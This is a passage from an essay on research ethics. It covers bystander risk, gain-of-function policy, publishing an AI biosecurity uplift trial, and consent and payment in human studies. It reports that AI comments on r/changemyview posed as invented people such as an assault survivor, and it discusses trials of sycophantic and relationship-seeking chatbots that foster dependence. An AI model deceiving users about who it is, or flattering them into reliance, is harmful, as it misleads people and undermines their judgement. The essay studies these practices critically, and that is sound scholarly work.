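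David Resnik and Richard Sharp took the other side in *Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research* (2006), as did Jonathan Kimmelman in *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005). The best argument for their side is that a volunteer's consent helps to justify the risk to that person, but a bystander has not consented. It would be odd for a board to scrutinise a small risk to a volunteer and ignore the same risk to the volunteer's husband. If he became infected, a lawsuit may not help him, because he might be unable to prove where he caught the infection.

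Seema Shah and colleagues faced the problem of risk to bystanders on the ethics panel that considered deliberately infecting volunteers with Zika. The virus can pass to a sexual partner and harm a fetus. Volunteers could promise to use contraception, but a partner who became infected would not have consented to the risk. Their 2018 paper, *Bystander Risk, Social Value, and Ethics of Human Research*, proposed a new review mechanism to address such questions before a particular study reaches a board.

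How well an ethics board can protect bystanders depends largely on how close they are to the study. A board reviewing a Zika trial already has the facts it needs to judge the risk to participants' partners, and it can require researchers to exclude some volunteers or isolate them until they are no longer infectious. Hausman and those who agree with him have little argument against that. Their objection to board review is much stronger when the risk is that someone will misuse the research, because the members of an ordinary board can't tell whether a paragraph about cell culture would help a terrorist. A group with the right knowledge should assess that danger instead.

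### Research that endangers people without studying them

Some dangerous research has no human subjects. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Papers published in 2012 described strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. An escaped strain might have infected people anywhere, but human-subjects rules did not apply because the subjects were ferrets.

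Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, argue that research ethics has concentrated on human subjects and left accidental infections to specialists in workplace health, and that this makes no moral sense. They would extend two requirements of the Nuremberg Code to research that threatens public health, even when it involves no human subjects. The expected results must benefit society and be unobtainable by any other method, and the risks must be proportionate to the humanitarian benefit.

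*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) had used the same Code to argue that even a moderate programme of such experiments would put many lives at risk. Small chances of infection add up across laboratories and years. If each laboratory had a 0.2% chance per year of infecting a worker, the chance of at least one infection across ten laboratories in ten years would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. Most such infections might spread no further, but one that started a pandemic could kill millions.

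The requirement that no other method would do is hard to apply, because scientists can nearly always say that only their experiment answers their exact question. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises a US funding framework for overlooking that different experiments can promote the same values. For example, a study of vaccines might protect people from bird flu just as well as a study of how the virus could become more contagious, though it answers a different question. The Massachusetts trial does fairly well by this standard, because written tests had not shown what novices could do in the lab, and the researchers used a harmless virus to find out.

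Critics of tighter control worry that it would block useful research. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, report that a workshop of scientists with differing opinions found research on infectious agents necessary for understanding, treating and preventing disease. The workshop also found that the disputed experiments make up a very small fraction of biological research. Both sides can use this second finding, because a narrow ban would stop little research, but officials who draw it too broadly could stop a great deal of work that was never in dispute.

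### The US policy of July 2026

The United States is now trying a ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve it, and calling for a new policy. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the policy on 28 July 2026 and described it as the first explicit federal prohibition (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

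The fullest description of the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research is in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The US government will not fund seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens, and research on "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. The policy appears to cover all pathogens instead of a fixed list. Scientists and universities must identify research that could cause serious harm and assess its risks and benefits before they apply for money. An independent board will then review any project that might fall under the ban, which funding agencies used to do. Violators can lose their federal funding and face a five-year ban on new grants in the life sciences.

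As in crash research, independent review is an improvement. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, who wanted the Nuremberg tests applied, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government had already paused remain on hold. About half relate to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If officials consider such work "dangerous", the critics have reason to worry.

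Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. The policy works through federal funding, and the government would need a new law from Congress to control privately funded research. Even a federally funded uplift study would probably fall outside the ban if its materials were harmless, because it changes what people can do without altering any pathogen.

### Two funders on the advisory board

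The Massachusetts trial was privately funded, and its researchers set up their own review of the danger from publishing. Hong and colleagues consulted a ten-member advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security about the study's design. The board also assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's three funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

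Unlike an ordinary ethics board, such a board can judge whether a paper would help attackers. A virologist can judge whether an account of novices' mistakes would save an attacker any time, and a security expert may know whether attackers lack that information. But the field is small, so many of the people with this knowledge work for the field's funders or hope for their grants. Excluding everyone with a connection to them might leave an independent board that couldn't understand the paper.

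The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models in the trial. An alarming result could bring those companies regulation and bad publicity, and it would also invite a security objection. An outsider could not tell whether the board had delayed the paper to protect the public or the companies. A funder devoted to biosecurity, such as Sentinel Bio, might instead favor publication, since evidence of danger makes its work look more important.

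There is no sign that either funder influenced the decision. But the trial found no large effect, so the board never had to choose between publishing and protecting the companies' interests. The researchers had also registered the trial before it began, which would have made it harder to suppress the result unnoticed. The funders' two representatives can't outvote the other eight board members, though they may sway colleagues who depend on them for money. An advisory board could limit funders' representatives to supplying information, as the Common Rule does with conflicted members of an ethics board, and publish its reasons and any changes it asked for.

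### Offering the comparison group AI afterwards

Researchers who run trials often offer the comparison group the treatment afterwards, because people who went without something useful for the study should not end up worse off than those who received it. If a trial found that an AI tutor helped students, giving it to the other students would be fair and harmless. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is meant to apply to trials in every domain, so advice to offer access afterwards needs an exception for cases where access itself is dangerous.

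The models in the Massachusetts trial lacked the usual safety classifiers. Offering them to the comparison group too would have exposed another 76 people to that risk without producing new data. The AI group could use the models only during sessions, so it had no continuing benefit that the comparison group lacked.

Researchers can be fair to the comparison group in other ways. Both groups in the Massachusetts trial had the same training in using AI, so the comparison group did not miss out on it. Researchers could also pay for a subscription to an ordinary model with its safeguards on. The consent form should explain these arrangements before anyone enrols. Someone who joined hoping to use an unrestricted model may otherwise feel cheated, and researchers might prefer not to recruit that person anyway.

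### Publishing the result

One reason to publish is that participants accepted risks and gave up their time for knowledge that would help other people. If the result stays in a company's files, the public may never get the benefit that justified those risks. Secrecy also misleads everyone else. Suppose 20 teams run uplift studies, five find a large effect, and those five don't publish for security reasons. The public record would then contain only the 15 reassuring studies, and a government relying on it would conclude there was nothing to worry about.

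Publication, however, is irreversible. A team that waits can still publish later, but it can't make readers forget what they have learned. The risk that true information will reach people who could do harm with it is called an information hazard. Even if most readers are responsible, one attacker can harm people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, describe this dilemma in biology, where people worry about both the research and its communication, even though such work often benefits society directly.

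Letting each team decide alone whether to publish a dangerous result makes a mistake more likely. If ten teams independently held the same dangerous result, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, the chance that at least one would publish is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason for teams to consult one another or accept a shared decision, though an overly cautious shared panel could suppress all ten papers.

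The two sides often argue about different parts of a paper. A government mainly needs to know how large the effect was, which models the researchers tested, who took part and whether anyone was hurt. An attacker would gain more from successful prompts, working protocols and advice on avoiding common mistakes. Hong and colleagues released their statistical plan and analysis code. In their data statement, they do not offer the participants' conversations with the models, which would be more useful to someone trying to repeat the work.

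Some findings are useful to both officials and attackers. Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA-assembly task. Officials could take this as evidence that AI was still unreliable at an important step, while an attacker could take it as a warning to look for help elsewhere. The case for publishing is stronger here because the warning is vague, anyone who tried the task would soon discover the problem, and later models may not make the same mistakes.

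Deciding what to publish is harder once a study is finished. In 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out details of the H5N1 ferret experiments, and in 2012 it supported publishing revised papers. By then the experiments were over and many people knew roughly what the scientists had done. Uplift researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding, before the first participant enrols, what they will publish whatever the result, what they will show only to governments, and when an independent panel will reconsider the rest.

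## Can AI manipulation be tested on people who know about it?

Fully explaining an AI manipulation test to participants can change the effect that researchers want to measure. People who know that a chatbot is trying to flatter them may stop believing its compliments, whereas a person warned that a robot arm is about to press on their hand will still feel pain. But if researchers hide the manipulation, they withhold something people need to know before they can properly consent.

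### Deception and debriefing

Deception means giving participants false information, such as saying that a person wrote a reply that came from an AI system. Incomplete disclosure means leaving out something relevant. Researchers might tell participants that they will talk to a chatbot, but not that it has been instructed to agree with everything. In an advance agreement to be misled, people accept before they join that researchers will mislead them or withhold something, without knowing the details. In a debriefing, researchers explain afterwards what they hid and try to correct any false beliefs they caused.

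The Common Rule permits deception if an ethics board waives or alters informed consent. The board may do this if a study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give people the missing information afterwards. A study that deceives people about its purpose can qualify for the exemption for benign behavioural interventions only if those people agreed in advance to be misled.

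An advance agreement respects people's choices better than debriefing them afterwards, because anyone who objects can decline to take part. However, participants who expect a trick may look for one. Debriefing avoids that problem, but it may not reverse a change of belief.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012 Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw on its site to test whether emotions spread between friends through text. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook and Hancock at Cornell University, where Guillory had been a graduate student.

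The experiment lasted a week and included people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. For one group, it hid some of their friends' positive posts from the News Feed, the page that shows what friends have shared. For another, it hid some negative posts. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the person loaded the page, depending on their user ID. Two control groups had posts hidden at random. Hidden posts remained visible on friends' own pages.

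People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per 10,000 words they wrote. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. These changes are tiny and may not reflect mood, since someone with fewer cheerful posts to answer may simply write fewer cheerful words. *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment* quotes a critic who thought the researchers trusted their tools too much.

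A small average change can result from large changes in a few people. The share of negative words rose by an average of 0.04 percentage points in a group of about 155,000 people. Everyone may have changed slightly, or the share may have risen from the usual 1.6% to 5.6% for only 1% of them (1,550 people). The paper describes no screening for depression and no debriefing.

No university ethics board reviewed the plan before Facebook carried it out. Cornell's board later concluded that Hancock had not engaged in research on people because he had seen only the results. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (The Laboratorium, 2014) collects the conflicting accounts. The paper's editor at the journal *PNAS* had understood from the authors that the board had approved the work as a study of existing data. Cornell said its two researchers had contributed only to initial discussions,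 the analysis and the writing, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. If the Cornell researchers helped design the experiment before it began, the board's reasoning is hard to accept.

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that the study had received no meaningful outside review. The study's paper had counted accepting the company's data policy as informed consent. That is a poor use of the term, because a general policy does not tell users what a particular experiment involves or how to leave it.

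Kramer replied that the experiment had affected about 1 in 2,500 users and had hidden very little from them. In a *Nature* statement led by the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, other defenders warned that harsh criticism could discourage valuable research and reinforce a belief that research is dangerous, according to the IU McKinney School of Law. Kramer and his co-authors had also argued that Facebook filters people's feeds all the time. This is a fair point about the size of the risk, but Facebook normally chose posts that it expected people to find relevant and engaging, whereas in the experiment it hid posts because of their emotional content, to see whether users' own emotions would change.

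In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an expression of concern. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Kramer said Facebook was improving its internal review.

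### AI comments on r/changemyview

More than a decade later, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People there post opinions for others to argue against and mark the replies that change their minds, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion.

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts and checked the AI's comments before posting them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that in some comments the AI posed as invented people, including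 a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. iAfrica reports that the AI's instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

An ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024. A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the Reddit experiment was one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation (Ho, 2025). The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, a board's refusal is binding.

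The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told users in April 2025 and complained to the university. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, who called the team's actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The moderators accepted other research. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that they had helped more than a dozen teams and that they cited an OpenAI experiment, which used an offline archive of the forum, as an acceptable alternative.

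The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written them.

Secrecy did produce some new knowledge, because an archive could not have shown whether users would notice the bots. The persuasion result is harder to interpret. Readers may have changed their minds because they believed they were hearing from a real survivor, in which case the result partly measures the effect of lying about who was speaking. The deception could also have hurt people in a way that an argument about tax policy would not, since a real survivor might have confided in an invented one.

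The researchers could have tried a less secretive method first. For example, they could have invited people to join a forum for several months and told them that some members would be bots with invented histories. Participants might have been more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, but anyone invited could have declined to take part.

The team decided not to publish its results. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but had warned the principal investigator. The ethics committee promised stricter oversight, and Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Not publishing respects the community's objections, but it also means users were deceived for findings that other scientists can't properly check.

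### Experiments with consent

Researchers have since studied similar effects on people who agreed to take part. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of emotional reliance run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports another, run by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with people. The table covers the last paper's live-chat experiment, one of three it reports.

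| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,539 people in the US enrolled and 981 completed | 2,028 UK adults enrolled and 1,820 reached the final session | 800 people in the US |
| Duration | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 5–10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | One 20-minute session |
| What researchers varied | Text or voice, and the topic | How strongly the AI sought a relationship, its memory, and the topic | Whether the AI defended or condemned the participant |
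| Main exclusions | Minors and people not fluent in English | Minors and people who failed attention or engagement checks | People with no suitable conflict to discuss |
| Way to stop harm | Staff watched for extreme use | A button ended the session and alerted researchers | None described |
| Debriefing | An off-boarding procedure, with mental health resources throughout | Weekly educational material and a full explanation at the end | An explanation that researchers had assigned the AI's stance |

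All three studies had approval from at least one ethics board or committee.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so growing loneliness may have led some to use it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot. It dropped people who missed three days in a row, and fewer than two in five enrolled participants finished. If people who felt worse were more likely to leave, the results understate the harm.

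Kirk and colleagues controlled the suspected cause more directly by adjusting an AI model's internal workings to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. When each week's conversations ended, people's sadness was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. A month of use did not discernibly improve participants' emotional or social health.

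The researchers also looked for people who came to like the AI less while becoming sadder at the end of each week. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern. About 800 participants had a warm version, so the trial itself may have produced the pattern in about 35 people. Even slight trends counted, and the pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction. This group was last measured at the final session, so the measurements can't show whether the attachment faded.

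Participants used the "Report Harm" button only for technical problems. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who are growing attached to a chatbot may not see anything to report. Both reliance trials measured attachment or dependence every week, so researchers could have set a score at which they would contact the participant or end the exposure, but neither paper's methods section describes such a rule. One of the UK trial's tests of the AI's influence was a weekly discussion of participants' willingness to continue in the study. An AI that can influence that decision could weaken people's freedom to leave, so researchers should remind participants outside the chat that leaving carries no penalty.

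In the live-chat experiment on sycophancy, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In a 2025 version of the paper, the researchers explain that they asked about relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. They also report telling the other AI to treat the participant's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The criticism could also have hurt people, so it was important to tell them afterwards that the AI's stance was not a real judgement.

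### Does knowing spoil the result?

These studies found effects in people who knew they were in an experiment, so researchers can't assume that an experiment must be secret to work. The studies still relied on incomplete disclosure. For example, participants in the sycophancy chat learned only afterwards that researchers had assigned the AI's stance.

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 801 people, telling some that a reply came from a person and others that it came from AI, though AI had written all the replies. The supposed source made no significant difference to how far sycophancy affected people's judgement or their willingness to make amends. A label saying "written by AI" may therefore offer little protection. A warning that the AI will take the reader's side could work better, but the researchers did not test one.

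To test whether AI manipulation still works on people who know about it, researchers could randomly give some participants a general consent form and others a specific warning. If the warning made no difference, later studies could disclose more. If it weakened the manipulation, companies could consider giving their users the same warning.

The quality of debriefing matters more when a study leaves people with a false belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. Everyone who had heard arguments for the theory then received a two-stage corrective debriefing, which included a conversation with another AI, and rated their belief again. Measuring belief again is better than assuming the debriefing worked, because researchers can then offer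 more help to anyone who is still convinced. Checking again some weeks later would show whether the correction lasts.

Participants may need less protection in studies that use AI to correct false beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports a trial with 789 people, some of whom talked to an AI that argued against conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt. MIT's ethics board ruled the trial exempt, and participants received a short debriefing at the end. Both studies used short conversations with a persuasive AI, so a board has to consider what the AI argues for as well as how long people talk to it.

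### The people left out

Excluding minors, people in crisis and people prone to delusion from trials protects them from a harmful chatbot, but it also means researchers learn least about the people who may be in most danger. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of US teenagers use AI companions. They also cite lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. Both reliance trials admitted only adults. Their published methods do not mention excluding adults with mental illness, but a few such people in a large sample have little effect on the average result.

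Large trials can also miss rare harms. If a chatbot triggered a serious delusion in 1 of every 10,000 users, a trial of 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of producing no cases, but the same chatbot would cause about 10,000 cases among 100 million users. Recruiting people at higher risk would make the harm easier to detect because more participants would suffer it.

A safer approach is to study vulnerable people who already use chatbots, and randomly offer some of them a version with stronger safeguards. Nobody would receive a more dangerous product than the one they had chosen, and clinicians could step in if someone's condition worsened. Teenagers, starting with the oldest, could take part if they agreed and a parent gave permission. But researchers should not give someone in a suicidal crisis a chatbot designed to increase dependence, even if that person consents. A crisis can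 impair the judgement that consent relies on, and the harm could be irreversible.

### Experiments on users

A university team needs an ethics board's decision, and usually consent, to talk to 800 people for 20 minutes. Private product testing usually falls outside the Common Rule, so a company can often make its chatbot warmer for millions of users without either. Kirk and colleagues sought two ethics reviews for a trial in which attachment peaked at a setting of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to about 0.28, so companies may already have been selling something close to the exposure tested in the trial.

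This supports the case for companies to run more trials. They change their products anyway, and if they don't compare versions, users face the same risks while nobody learns from them. Companies also have enough users to detect uncommon harms, and can follow those users for longer than a month. Some researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed wanted large experiments of this kind to inform policy. One argued that companies doing risky research should work more like academics. But in Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, an expert named Meslin warned that attacking Facebook could make such research more secretive.

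More trials are not always better. A company may measure whether a warmer chatbot keeps people subscribed but not whether it makes them lonelier. Some experiments should not take place at all, such as secretly making a chatbot more manipulative to see how many users become dependent. Those users can't refuse, the company may profit from the harm, and a debriefing may not end the dependence. A trial is much easier to justify when it compares the current product with a version the company expects to be safer.

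Companies could invite users to join a standing research panel. Members would agree in advance that the chatbot's behaviour might change without notice, within stated limits. They could leave at any time and keep the ordinary product. An outside board would approve each experiment and receive reports of harm, and the company would commit beforehand to publishing the results. People who join may be more confident or less vulnerable than other users, so the company would still need to watch for harm among users who did not join.

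## What do consent, pay and injury compensation achieve?

Consent can fail even without deception, because someone who has been told the whole truth may still be unable to foresee the harm or afford to leave. How well consent protects people depends on what they know when they agree, at what point they can leave and what they would lose by leaving.

### Five ways of agreeing

The most familiar way to consent is to sign a form before a single exposure. Under the Common Rule, the form must begin with the key information, explain the risks and the right to leave, and not make anyone give up the right to sue for negligence, according to eCFR. Someone who signs up for one sled ride therefore knows the planned force and can refuse until the sled moves. After that, they can skip only the follow-up tests. They may also not have fully understood what they agreed to. *Research Participant Bill of Rights*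 (Rothstein, 2025) cites numerous studies in which many participants did not carefully read, understand or remember what they had signed.

With renewed consent, researchers ask volunteers again before each increase in severity. A volunteer who has just been struck by a pendulum at 0.8 metres per second has a better idea of what a blow at 0.9 would be like than any form could give. Volunteers lose little by leaving between steps, unless payment depends on finishing. Rothstein similarly proposes that doctors in medical research seek consent for each test and remind people that they may refuse, though refusing might end their part in the study. Asking again helps only if harm shows up before the next step, so it would do little for a sailor whose mild concussions add up over 18 months.

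Continuing consent lets people stop during an exposure. When a machine clamped the Magdeburg volunteers, they could push a switch to release themselves at once, so they could respond to the pain they felt instead of having to predict it. In a study that lasts weeks, people also need information they can't get from their own bodies. The Common Rule has researchers share, where appropriate, significant new findings that might change someone's mind about continuing.

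An employment contract is much vaguer. A new moderator knows the wage and the kind of work, but not what will be in the queue next month. The moderator can resign at any time, but may lose their income and health insurance. A manager usually decides whether a moderator can refuse a single item.

A content warning on a task platform gives annotators the least information and the quickest way to leave a task. An annotator may learn only that the task contains offensive language, not how severe it is or how much there will be. Annotators can close the task in a second, but they usually earn nothing for unfinished work and may worry that abandoning tasks will lead to fewer new ones.

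### Why a willing person may still be unprotected

Researchers can't disclose a risk they don't know about. They can warn that a procedure may have unforeseeable risks, and the Common Rule requires them to do so where appropriate, but this warning doesn't help anyone decide whether the pay or the purpose is worth the risk.

Cumulative distress is hard to foresee even when the material is familiar. A person who copes well with an hour of abusive text still knows little about how they will feel after a year of it. An employer could give new annotators a paid trial week with representative material, then ask every few months whether they want to continue. Their consent would be meaningful only if the employer could offer them other work at the same wage.

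Employees and students may understand the risk well and still feel unable to refuse. Using a recruiter from outside the chain of command, who never tells the supervisor or professor who declined, helps more than explaining the risk better. In a team of five, though, everyone will soon know who declined.

The Common Rule also requires researchers to give people enough opportunity to discuss and consider whether to take part. A confidentiality agreement can remove that opportunity if it stops a red-teamer from describing the work to a doctor, lawyer or relative before agreeing to do it.

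Because consent is so fallible, the Declaration of Helsinki holds researchers responsible for protecting participants even after they consent. Rothstein quotes this passage to argue that signing a form should not count as waiving one's other rights.

### Too much money, or too little

Critics of research payments often conflate undue inducement with exploitation. Undue inducement means that an offer is so attractive that it distorts people's judgement of the risk. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, for example by paying too little for what they endure. A board that cuts payments to avoid undue inducement can therefore cause exploitation. Neither is coercion, which involves a threat. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, treat undue influence as a corruption of judgement and find most incentives innocuous.

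The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel goes further, arguing in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) that a study that meets the other ethical requirements can't unduly induce anyone. Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* describes a later version of the argument, which he made with colleagues. In this version, an offer is an undue inducement only if it is very attractive, undermines someone's judgement and leads them to accept serious risks to their fundamental interests. But an ethics board should already have rejected any study with an unreasonable balance of risk and benefit, so even someone whose judgement is undermined by the money should end up in a reasonable study. If the board has wrongly approved a study, the problem is the study itself, and reducing the payment won't make it safer.

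One objection is that a risk may be reasonable for most people but not for, say, a volunteer who hides a heart condition to earn a fee. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, accept that some volunteers lie for money but note evidence that larger payments don't make this more common. Medical checks and registers of participants would deal with the problem more directly than lower fees.

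Al and colleagues think Emanuel overlooks a different kind of undue inducement. A woman might distrust a research institute and strongly want to stay away, but enrol because she can't turn down the money. Even if the risk is small and she understands it exactly, they think the payment wrongs her if, on reflection, she would feel that the decision was not her own. They suggest measuring regret and dropout to detect this.

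They would therefore limit incentives to about €100 until there is better evidence. Al and colleagues argue that a low incentive can't be exploitative because nobody is owed one. The limit would apply only to extra money meant to attract people, not to reimbursement for expenses or compensation for time and inconvenience. In practice, though, a volunteer who receives $500 for an afternoon of pain can't easily tell which dollars are compensation. The limit would also leave the woman as short of money as before.

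Both sides of the debate over pay appeal to justice. Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) argue in an open letter with 64 signatories, *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, that low pay shifts risk onto poorer people, who are more willing to accept small sums. They consider underpayment far more common than undue influence, and want boards to ask whether a payment is enough. Al and colleagues reply that healthy volunteers already tend to be poor, so higher payments might attract even more poor people before they attract anyone rich.

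### What happens when researchers offer more

Between 2017 and 2019, Scott Halpern and colleagues tested these worries with patients deciding whether to join two real trials, and published the results in 2021. One trial compared ways to stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned each patient an offer.

| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
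|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 patients) | 21.8% consented | 35.9% at $200 | 47.1% at $500 |
| Walking (642 patients) | 45.4% consented | 48.1% at $100 | 43.0% at $300 |

Payment clearly raised consent in the smoking trial but made no significant difference in the other trial. The researchers tested for undue inducement by asking patients how risky the trial seemed. If money led people to disregard risk, those who saw more risk should have become less inclined to refuse as the payment rose. The researchers found no evidence of this in either trial, and higher payments did not disproportionately draw in poorer patients. Patients offered more money did not spend significantly less time on the risk sections of the consent form or feel significantly more coerced.

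The result on coercion is also relevant to the objection from Al and colleagues, since a patient who enrolled against her will might be expected to report some pressure. But Halpern made only a narrow claim to MDedge, that the study should settle doubts about "moderate incentives in low-risk trials". Neither trial offered thousands of dollars for something painful or dangerous.

Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, reanalysed the data and found that payment was associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients. A smaller gap is welcome in a trial that might help its patients, but it would need more scrutiny in a test that offers healthy people only pain and a fee, because it could mean that a disadvantaged group was taking on more of the burden.

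*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) offered 671 US undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Most could first choose between a video on reasons to eat the insects and one on reasons not to. The higher offer raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%, so money biased the search for information.

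The students then decided whether to accept. Afterwards they had to look at and touch the insects, and state the lowest payment they would take to eat them. A student who had accepted $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About 20% of choices were mistakes at $3, compared with just under 10% at $30, because the larger payment was more often enough to make up for the disgust.

However, the first price might have influenced the second. When Ambuehl adjusted for this, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains, but no way of weighing the two supported allowing the task at $3 and forbidding it at $30. A second experiment, in which 406 people could accept €20 to €80 for risking a loss of €100, also did not support a cap on payment.

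These experiments weaken the case for capping pay in ordinary studies. They can't show how people judge a small chance of permanent injury, because people can't inspect that risk beforehand as they can a tray of insects.

### A volunteer at $500 and an annotator at $2

Suppose a robotics laboratory offers $500 for an afternoon of clamping tests. An ethics board has approved the tests, a doctor has examined the volunteer, and the volunteer controls the release switch. Even if the volunteer takes part only for the money, the fee is not obviously an undue inducement. A board member who feels uneasy about the sum would do better to ask whether the tests are more dangerous than the board assumed.

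The Sama annotators in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, or $12 to $18 for a nine-hour shift. By the workers' count of 150 to 250 passages a shift, they earned roughly 5 to 12 cents for each description of abuse or violence. By Sama's count of 70, they earned 17 to 26 cents. Pay this low is unlikely to cloud anyone's judgment about taking the job. The worry is that the workers needed the job while the companies kept most of the value of the labels, which can be unfair even if the workers understood the terms and had no better offer.

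A large raise for annotators would not necessarily be enough. Emanuel's argument assumes that a board has already excluded unreasonable risks, and usually no board reviews an annotator's work. Generous pay could therefore keep someone in a job that is making them ill. The employer should first limit the exposure and then pay properly for what remains.

The timing of payment also affects how free people are to leave a study. A large bonus for finishing makes leaving expensive, even if the consent form says they can leave at any time. The Massachusetts uplift trial paid a completion bonus, but people who left kept their hourly pay for the time they had worked. Paying for each session, with at most a small bonus at the end, leaves people freer to quit.

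### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006 the US company Parexel ran the first human trial of TGN1412 at its unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The German company TeGenero had developed the drug, an antibody, for diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and leukaemia. Six healthy young men received it at almost the same time, and two others received a placebo. Each volunteer's fee was £2,000, according to 4NI's *Drug trial victims offered 5,000*.

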